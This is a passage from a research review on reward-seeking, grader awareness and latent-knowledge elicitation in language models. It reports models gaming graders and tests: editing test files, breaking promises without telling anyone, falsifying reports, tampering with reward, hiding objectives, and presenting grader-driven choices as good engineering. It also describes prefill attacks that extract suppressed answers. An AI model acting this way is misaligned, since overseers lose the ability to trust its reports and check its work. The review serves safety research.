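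This avoids having to translate the predictor's concepts, but the answer is less useful. The owner can't tell from an alarm whether the diamond is safe, and a new but honest plan might also set it off.

Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version on their quirky models. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them, and measured how far each new case was from its centre. The detector needed no examples of Bob's behaviour, and with the best probes it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average score of 0.95.

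Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), however, found no detector that worked across all the models and tasks they tested. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, they tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules, some of which worked very well on some tasks. They concluded that such detectors may be good enough where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

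### Models that describe another model's activations

Much of the recent work uses a language model as the reporter, as Pan and colleagues did with their decoder. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends their approach to arbitrary questions, calling the trained decoder an *activation oracle*. In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that a model hinted at but never stated. In another, it had to discover that fine-tuning had made a model misaligned, although the oracle had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

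An oracle can answer correctly without reporting anything the other model knows. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so the oracle may recover that text and answer from its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this with questions about six kinds of fact, such as which currency a country uses. They compared two methods, Pan and colleagues' and an older, training-free one called Patchscopes, with a model that saw only the original text and the question.

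| What answers the question | Correct with Llama 3 | Correct with Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' method, from activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, from activations | 38% | 27% |
| The same language model, from the text alone | 64% | 68% |

Access to the activations gave no overall advantage. Li and colleagues then trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from Llama 3's activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama 3. That copy also answered about 64% correctly, averaged over the six kinds of fact. The activations therefore contained enough of the text to explain the decoder's average score.

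Li and colleagues also tested whose knowledge the answers reflect, using a describing model that knows things the described model doesn't. The describer often answered from its own knowledge. This is much like the human simulator, which also takes the observations from inside the network and then draws someone else's conclusions from them. Using an unrelated model as the describer didn't easily solve the problem. Ministral, trained to describe Llama 3's activations, answered at most 20% of the questions correctly on any of the six kinds of fact.

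These tests don't cover the newer oracles. The secret-word task is a stricter test than a question about currencies because the word never appears in the text. But the hints are meant to help a reader guess the word, so a convincing result needs a comparison with a model that sees only the hints.

The way researchers train oracles makes the question more pressing. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes how to train an oracle built on a 27-billion-parameter model. Tasks about the model's user make up 37.5% of the training data. In the other 62.5%, the oracle predicts surrounding text, the model's response or the next step of its written reasoning. Researchers can check these predictions against actual text, much as the SmartVault's owner can check easy scenes. They have no comparable supply of labels for what a model knows but never writes down.

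Oracles can also fail by missing information or describing it too vaguely. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test of publicly released oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

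Other methods use the model as its own interpreter, or avoid written descriptions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, with direct access to the model's internal states. *MechELK* (2026) looks for internal features that carry knowledge and alters them to check that they affect the output. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. This figure would be more informative alongside how often the method "finds" knowledge in models that never had it.

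In some experiments, researchers recovered hidden knowledge without examining the model's internals. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to describe a secret word without saying it. Both questioning the model and examining its internals could reveal the word. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, later in 2025) studies three families of models trained to use a fact and deny knowing it. One family wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In all three settings, the most effective techniques were versions of the *prefill attack*, in which the researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

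A prefill attack works when the model can already state the fact but has learned not to. The human simulator has no suppressed answer, so if someone starts its reply with "The truth about the diamond is", it will still complete the sentence with what a person would have concluded from the video.

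## What experiments on language models show

Researchers use probes and prefill attacks to look for an answer that a model already has. They can also change the feedback, or what the model believes about it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This should affect a policy that works out each time what its grader will approve, but not the intended policy.

Experiments on language models can support three different claims: that a model represents its grader, that it acts on this representation, and that training made it do so. A model that mentions hidden tests in its reasoning evidently represents a grader, but it might have written the same program without considering those tests. Even if considering them did change the program, the tendency to do so might come from text the model was trained on before reinforcement learning began.

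### Early experiments with fallible judges

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested what a capable model learns from a worse judge. A small model labelled a set of questions, with some mistakes, and the researchers trained a larger model on those labels. As in the parcel example, the larger model could learn to answer correctly or to reproduce its teacher's mistakes. It usually did better than its teacher, so it hadn't copied every error, but it copied some and did worse than the same model trained on correct labels. In one test, GPT-4 learned language tasks from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, with a loss that reinforced its own confident answers. This closed nearly 80% of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

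Larger students also agreed with their teachers' errors less often. The researchers warned that this might not hold for human teachers. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a student to predict, whereas a model trained on human text has been trained extensively to predict what people write.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied training that rewards approval. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge either short programs or answers to questions about long passages. After RLHF, the model convinced these people more often but was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. In a later debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, an AI judge's approval similarly kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

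In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automatic evaluations, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

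These cases are good evidence that training on flawed approval can produce behaviour that earns undeserved approval. They don't show that the models represented their judges. GPT-4o would have earned the same ratings with only a habit of agreeing with users, just as the robot hand earned its reward by hovering in front of the ball.

### A model taught its reward model's mistakes

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues separated knowing about a grader from acting on that knowledge. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles, memos and paper abstracts claiming that reward models make 52 specific mistakes, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate and penalising replies that recommend seeing a doctor. After this stage, the model exploited the mistakes about as rarely as before.

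The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes, first with example replies and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model. The trained model also exploited the other five much more often, although this training had not rewarded it for doing so. It also adapted to mistakes it had just read about. In one test, the researchers showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers containing code blocks, and asked about a different article on solar panels. The model put part of its answer in an unnecessary code block.

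Learning 47 separate habits would not explain why the model's behaviour also changed on the other five mistakes. Marks and colleagues therefore have strong evidence that their model acts on beliefs about what reward models score highly, and that the second stage of training caused this. But they designed the training to produce such a model, so their result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces one.

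The researchers also trained the model to hide its objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, while the team that could only exchange messages with the model failed. The task may have been unrealistically easy for the successful teams, because a small part of that data stated the fictional mistakes outright.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

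Nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary model is following its grader, and behavioural tests can't reveal this while the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore wanted to create a conflict between the grader's rewards and the developers' aims.

One way to do this is to describe a grader in the prompt. In one evaluation, the user asks for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains stray metadata about a grader that rewards even numbers. A checkpoint of o3 saved near the end of one stage of training reasoned about the grader and answered 4. An odd number would have been harder to interpret, because the model could have given it either to help the user or because it suspected a test and guessed that the real grader rewards helping the user. In a similar test, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

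Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs through *synthetic document finetuning*, the same kind of training on invented documents that Marks and colleagues used. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. The documents describe what someone prefers or rewards, but never how an AI system responds, since the model could simply imitate that response.

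Most of the beliefs concern three choices of programming style that have no right answer: building a list with a compact expression called a *list comprehension* or with a for-loop, using single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or letting them stop the program. The documents attribute preferences to four *authorities*: the grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The researchers expected the law to matter least to a coding model, so they used it as a baseline.

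Teaching the model a single belief gives an ambiguous result. If it learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too and be writing them for the users' benefit. The researchers call this inference *belief transfer*, and they saw it in preliminary experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law prefers comprehensions, concluded that the leadership endorses the law, and wrote comprehensions.

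The solution is to give the model two beliefs that conflict. One copy learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that another authority D prefers its opposite, ¬f. A second copy of the same model learns the reverse. If R is the share of outputs that contain the feature, the gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

In the invented examples below, f is the use of comprehensions and D stands for the users.

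| What the model does | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions when the preferences are reversed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 20% | 70 |
| Follows the users | 20% | 90% | −70 |
| Ignores both | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Writes more comprehensions because the documents mention them | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The last row shows another advantage of using two copies. Both have read about comprehensions, so any effect of merely reading about them cancels out.

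Højmark and colleagues use log-odds instead of percentages when they average over features and tasks. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so does a rise from 95% to about 96.6%. Both changes therefore produce the same log-odds gap, so the gap can still show an effect on a model that already used the feature nearly always.

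The gap measures only one form of the feedback-modelling policy. A model that contains a fixed copy of its old grader could keep satisfying that grader and show no gap.

### Checking the method on models with known targets

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap identifies the right authority by training three models, each to please a known authority. They started from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and instructed it to act for the grader, the users or the leadership. They kept the runs in which it did so and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that authority appeared to be its own goal. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the rewritten runs.

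On short Python problems, every model favoured the authority it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions. Results on the other three sets of tasks were mostly the same, except that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader on all three.

The researchers think the training was at fault there rather than the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing model had learned its role least well, although it moved towards users compared with the original. This explanation is plausible, but it means the sign of a single gap is a weak guide to what a model learned in training. The change in the gap between two versions of the same model is more informative.

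### Later checkpoints of o3

The main experiment uses four checkpoints of o3 taken during a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions per pair. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over the users, the leadership and European law grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 in each case. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, although they should also have grown if later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents.

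The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about broken promises, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why. On the tasks with a smaller rise, the model may seek reward less or may fail to recall the documents.

The same study also tested a conflict between honesty and completing a task. In the broken-promises task, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the work without that tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completion no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

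| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards completion | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards completion, so those documents didn't make a truthful model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty stopped it from breaking its promise, which it had usually done before, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much less common, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

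In one transcript, the late checkpoint writes that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, and then that unit tests will decide its grade. It makes the promise and breaks it without telling anyone. The researchers chose this transcript because it is striking. On a second task, where the model faces penalties unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, the gap in measured rates was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

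These results support the claim that the late checkpoint acts on beliefs about its grader. They also suggest that training caused this, since both checkpoints come from the same run, but they don't show which part of the training was responsible. In a discussion of the post by Højmark and colleagues, one reader suggested that the model had already learned about tests and evaluators from ordinary text, and that reinforcement learning strengthened those concepts whenever they helped it earn reward.

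### Models trained to cheat on tests

If reward-seeking and reward hacking often go together, a model trained to hack should have a larger gap. Redwood Research supplied two such models, which had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in training them, so this is a stronger check than the one on their own models. The figures below are gaps in the grader's favour for comprehensions on short Python problems, averaged over all three opponents.

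| Model | Before training to hack | After training to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents in this experiment are about programming style and never mention editing tests. A narrow habit of editing tests would be unlikely to make a model more responsive to its grader's preference in quotation marks, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned a more general tendency to satisfy graders.

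The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less deeply. The documents may also have suited it badly, because it comes from a different company, Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's leadership isn't a natural authority for it. On the broken-promises task, its gaps after training were smaller or even negative, with wide margins of error, mainly because it almost never used one of the two error-handling styles.

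The same reader had expected safety training to make a model side with OpenAI's leadership, but pointed out that the unmodified gpt-oss-120b was already safety-trained and still leaned towards the grader by 33 points. The lack of safety training may therefore not fully explain the result for o3.

### What could be wrong with the measurement

The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one family of models. Most of the tasks are short and simple, unlike the long research projects where developers would most want to trust a model. Højmark and colleagues also compared the grader with only a few authorities, so something they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could influence behaviour more than the grader.

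The finetuning is a further problem because every gap was measured in a copy finetuned on millions of words of fiction, while the conclusion is about the original model. The documents might have changed the copy in other ways, and the researchers didn't broadly compare copies and originals on unrelated prompts. The documents about one authority might also be more believable or more flattering than those about another. This could bias any single gap, but the researchers argue that it can't explain a change between checkpoints finetuned on the same documents.

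A small gap on a new model is hard to interpret because it could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and a model that can recite a belief when asked may not recall it during a task. The concepts in the documents may also differ from the model's own, which is a mild version of the ontology mismatch in the SmartVault. A model whose concept of its grader differs from the one in the documents might respond unpredictably.

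The models with known targets may also be a poor guide. They learned their roles from relatively few examples, which probably taught them surface patterns instead of deep preferences.

The method may also fail on more capable models. In the discussion of their post, Højmark and colleagues say that false documents may stop working on models with a more coherent picture of the world, and that developers could probably train even current models to recognise planted facts. A model that recognised them could hide its real preferences.

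### Reasoning about graders in training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same stretch of o3's training by examining the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Their OpenAI post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, introduced the term metagaming. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over this stretch, although its training included no alignment tests. o3 never wrote this on tests of engineering ability, but its broader reasoning about oversight and scoring increased on both kinds of test.

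In the task about falsifying reports, reasoning about oversight became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase there can't be explained by the model simply writing more. What was at stake also mattered. Remarks about evaluation became much more common over training when OpenAI told the model that a high score on a quiz would prevent its deployment, but not when a low score would prevent it.

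This is good evidence that the model represents graders and that training increased its reasoning about them, but weaker evidence that this reasoning affects its behaviour. In one task, the model was asked to give a safety board a copy of private survey answers, which it could falsify. During training, it considered more possibilities about what the task might reward, but its rate of misconduct ended close to its starting level. Successful reward hacking also remained very rare across the training tasks. The model did search its surroundings for a grader more often, so some of its behaviour changed along with its reasoning.

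According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, o3 also came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions during this training. This is closer to evidence of how the model acts, but the hints are in the prompt, so the model may have treated the situation as a possible test.

The model's reasoning can be hard to interpret. It began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be assessing it, and the researchers found these only by reading many transcripts. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical essay, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all. The contrastive measurement avoids this dispute because it relies on a model's behavior, not an interpretation of its reasoning.

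Reasoning about graders persisted through release. On an impossible coding task, it appeared in 62.1% of attempts at the end of this stage and in 58.3% for the released o3. On the report-falsification task, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. Such reasoning appears to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

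### Grader awareness that models don't write down

A model can also represent its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading the internal activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that the model's tendency to reason about grading appeared to affect its behaviour only modestly, but calls the trend worth watching.

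Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one later model, reports an analysis using *natural language autoencoders*, which turn a network's activations into short written descriptions. The researchers sampled 50 points in each coding episode and looked for descriptions that mentioned a grader. Most of these noted only that a grader existed. Others described the model considering how the grader would interpret its actions, and the researchers called these *exploitative*.

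In one example from outside that survey, a coding agent found the finished solution in its project's history and used it. In its visible reasoning, the agent presented this choice as ordinary good engineering. The description of its activations mentioned reasoning that "must appear as 'good engineering practice'" and not just as matching the grader. Such descriptions can be wrong, like the answers of the activation oracles in the previous section, so Anthropic compared them with results from probes and found broad agreement.

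Grader awareness was more common in coding environments where Anthropic had judged in advance that a model could exploit an AI grader. It also increased during training in those environments, and exploitative grader awareness occurred almost nowhere else. A model that had only read about graders before reinforcement learning wouldn't obviously show this pattern.

Anthropic tested whether the awareness affects behaviour by suppressing it through changes to the model's activations during a task. The model then less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct or announced that it was following instructions. Its reward also fell, as one would expect if these habits had earned higher scores. The suppression mostly affected how the model presented its solutions and did not change their overall content, and the researchers saw no egregious increase in misconduct.

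This experiment connects an internal representation to behaviour more directly than counting remarks in written reasoning does. Anthropic weakened the model's representation of a grader, whereas the o3 experiment changed what the model believed the grader wanted and made that conflict with what other people wanted. Weakening the representation can show that certain habits depend on it, but not that the model would side with the grader against its developers. Højmark and colleagues accordingly describe Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

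Anthropic also ran these analyses on a version of the model that differed in important ways from the released one. Grader awareness was low in records of the model's use inside the company, which suggests that it depends on something specific to training. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so the model must also be responding to other features of the prompts.

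## Training changes tried in practice

Developers can't yet tell from ordinary behaviour which policy a model has learned, so in training they mostly change the feedback or the tasks. A language model learns in many *training environments*, each with tasks, tools and a grader. Some environments reward cheating, and some leave no honest way to finish the task.

### Repairing faulty graders

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a repair of such environments. In February 2026, the company saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

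By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

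Repairs like these enlarge the agreement set. In the parcel example, correcting the 200 wrong labels would remove the truthful policy's disadvantage, but that policy would then only tie with one that predicts the corrected labels.

Repairs may still influence which of the equally scoring policies training finds. With a sound grader, a model gets little more reward from thinking about the grader than from simply doing the task, so training reinforces thinking about the grader less. To see what happens without repairs, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or could have hacked. It became strongly motivated to get high scores, and in simulated tests it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

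This is good evidence that training in hackable environments can lead a model to seek high scores in general. It is weaker evidence about what models learn from repaired environments, because a model trained on 80 known failures is an extreme case and nobody has a flawless set of environments for comparison.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

Developers can also add training cases in which the unwanted rule fails, such as the game levels where the coin moves. This corrects a fixed habit but not a policy that predicts what the grader will reward.

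Even with fixed habits, good examples may only teach a model where to behave well. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers to standard test questions almost disappeared. When the prompt asked for the answer in a code template, misaligned answers were ten times as common, though still only 0.41% of answers.

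Mixing the two kinds of data left a much larger gap. When insecure code made up 20% of the examples, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were when the prompt included the template.

Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used prompts resembling ordinary chat to give safety training to models that had already learned to hack their rewards. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

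These results don't show that the models were reasoning about graders, since a model can just associate good behaviour with chat and bad behaviour with code. But in either case, a developer who tests only in the settings that safety training covered will see no bad behaviour.

### Asking for what the grader rewards

If a grader is hard to repair, developers can change the training prompts instead. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, so the faulty feedback rewards the model for following instructions. After training, developers remove the instruction and hope that the behaviour stops.

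The developers could instruct the parcel system to report whether the photograph seems to show the parcel. All 10,000 labels would be correct answers to that question, including the 200 for empty cartons. The intended policy's loss would fall to zero without anyone having to find the wrong labels, although the developers would need to know what kind of mistake the judge makes.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small language model. They trained it on programming problems whose example solutions all cheated by returning the one value that the visible test expected, and they added an instruction to write code that passes only that test. After training, they removed the instruction and checked the model's solutions to new problems against the visible test and two hidden ones. The model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained without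 the instruction. With two of the four wordings they tried, it did better than it had before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

An appendix to the paper gives a rough formula for the effect:

T_after − T_before = k (T* − T_instr).

T_before and T_after are the rates of cheating without the instruction, before and after training. T_instr is the rate with the instruction before training, and T* is the rate that training pushes the model towards. The factor k is the share of training's effect that carries over to prompts without the instruction. If T_instr already equals T*, training doesn't change how often the model cheats.

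Suppose that T* is 90%, T_before is 5% and k is 1. (These numbers are invented.)

| Instruction in training | Cheating it produces before training | Cheating without it after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90% |
| Weak | 40% | 55% |
| Strong | 80% | 15% |

The formula fits the experiments only loosely. In four of five cases, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training also suppressed it better after training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, the programming experiment above, no instruction made the original model cheat, so the formula predicts no benefit, but the instructions still helped. Wichers and colleagues think the original model didn't respond because it hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions.

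In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the Spanish examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and the French examples had no instruction, the trained model never answered in Spanish. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour.

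MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning at Anthropic. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it reduced emergent misalignment there by 75% to 90%, and the company has begun using it when training its production models.

Like grader repair, inoculation closes a gap between what developers ask for and what they reward, which is why Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy. It doesn't penalise the feedback-modelling policy, which gets full reward with or without the instruction. It may make that policy less likely to develop, since a model that follows its instructions now gets just as much reward. A model that already predicts its grader could still cheat after training wherever it expects a grader that can't detect it.

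### Side effects of inoculation

An inoculation instruction can become a trigger for the behaviour it was meant to contain. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions in an unusual format, with answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography. Models trained without inoculation said "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for their name in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten said "Hitler" at most 1% of the time. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100% in the models on which inoculation had worked.

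Other prompts had the same effect in some of the models. Asking for humour in roleplay raised the rate to 90% in some models and left it at zero in others. Even telling a model never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back. When the inoculation was worded differently, only prompts very close to the original brought it back.

These triggers look more like learned word associations than reasoning about a grader, because a policy that searches its prompt for clues about what the grader rewards would not be expected to treat a prohibition as permission.

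The side effects were smaller when the training resembled reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. When the instruction was present, it gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on false answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers.

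Including written reasoning in the training data also seemed to help. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1%, although the new data without the reasoning already lowered it to 6.3%. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test full reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues did, but they measured their reduction without the training instruction in the prompt, so their result doesn't rule out a hidden trigger.

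Wichers and colleagues found other drawbacks to inoculation. In two of the six models they tested, it made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to. Preliminary runs suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training, and small changes in wording sometimes had large effects.

### Alignment training and awareness of the grader

Developers also run *alignment training*, which directly rewards honest or cautious behaviour. A model that loses reward for deceiving someone may become more honest, or it may only update its predictions of what graders penalise. In the second case, the training does not change how the model behaves when it predicts a different grader or none.

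Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues as preliminary support for this concern. The study found that alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. This result is consistent with training that changed the model's beliefs about the grader but not its motives. It could also have a simpler cause. For instance, models that notice graders may also be better at recognising the style of a training task, and may apply what they learn only to tasks in that style.

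Alignment training has measurable benefits. In an assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic studied *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing. Adding alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced this on a test kept out of training. The August post also reports that such environments can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking.

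Of the changes discussed so far, this one comes closest to acting on the model's motives. But a model can pass a test for the wrong reason if it recognises that it is being tested. Repeating the contrastive-belief measurement before and after alignment training would be more informative than the test result alone. It is also uncertain how long the benefits last. In a post about AI agents that design alignment training, Anthropic calls its evaluations "only proxies" for misalignment in real use, and says it didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

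### Rewarding honest reports separately

In December 2025, OpenAI described training a model to follow its answer with a *confession*, a report on whether it did what it was supposed to do. The confession gets its own reward, which depends only on whether the report is honest and doesn't affect the answer's reward. A model that cheated can therefore admit it without losing reward. Decoupled approval uses a similar separation, so that taking an action can't inflate that action's score.

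Someone still has to judge whether the report is honest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model cheats on 10 of 100 tasks and the judge can find the evidence in only six of those 10. She grades each report on whether it matches what she believes happened.

| Report | Approved if she rejects admissions she can't confirm | Approved if she trusts every admission |
|---|---|---|
| Admits all 10 cases | 96 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
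| Admits only the 6 she can find | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Admits cheating on every task | 6 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

A strict judge prefers a model that admits only what the judge would have discovered anyway, so the model learns to apply the feedback-modelling policy to its report. A trusting judge can't tell an honest model from one that confesses indiscriminately. Anthropic had a similar problem with over-admission in training that it rolled back in February, where Claude Mythos Preview kept exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

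The judge of a confession has an easier job than the judge of the answer, because after an admission she knows where to look. If she can confirm all ten cases once the model points them out, the honest report also gets 100. The two reports tie again, but the model has a fair chance of learning the honest one, because admitting only the six cases requires it to predict which ones the judge will find, and reporting honestly does not. This advantage is probably largest for blatant cheating, which the model is very likely to recognise as cheating, and smallest where the model has reasoned its way to the conclusion that it did nothing wrong.

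Separately rewarded reports therefore enlarge the agreement set, possibly by a lot, without eliminating the rival.

### Forecasting when hacking will take over

Developers can't repair every environment in advance, so it would help to know before a training run how soon hacking will spread. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a simulator to predict this. They define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts cheat.

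For each programming problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or neither. It doesn't model the network itself. At each step, it draws some attempts at random and updates the probabilities. The update rules, which are fitted to real training runs, describe how a reward for one kind of attempt on one problem affects behaviour on the others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of likely onset times.

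Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset in eight new training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3%, and the predicted and actual orders of the set-ups had a rank correlation of 0.85. Estimating the onset from five actual runs of each set-up gave an error of 23.5%, because runs with identical settings can differ widely.

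How often a model hacked before training did not determine how soon hacking took over. Giving a model more attempts at each problem could make hacking take over sooner. If one attempt in 1,000 is a hack, 16 attempts at a problem will include at least one hack about 1.6% of the time, and 64 attempts will about 6.2% of the time, so training has more chances to find and reinforce hacking. Starting with easy problems also tended to make hacking take over sooner, possibly because correct solutions are rarer on the hard problems that come later, so hacks have less competition. In real training runs, four problem orderings that the researchers had chosen with the help of a simulator delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orderings.

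Hacking can therefore be forecast under favourable conditions. The tests covered only small models and two known loopholes, both with reliable detectors, and the simulator needs reference runs on the same problems. A late onset doesn't mean clean training, since 40% of attempts could already be hacks before it. The forecast also doesn't separate the two policies, because it counts only hacks that a detector can find. A model that avoids a loophole because it predicts detection looks the same as one that would avoid it even if detection were impossible.

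### How far developers think hacking can be removed

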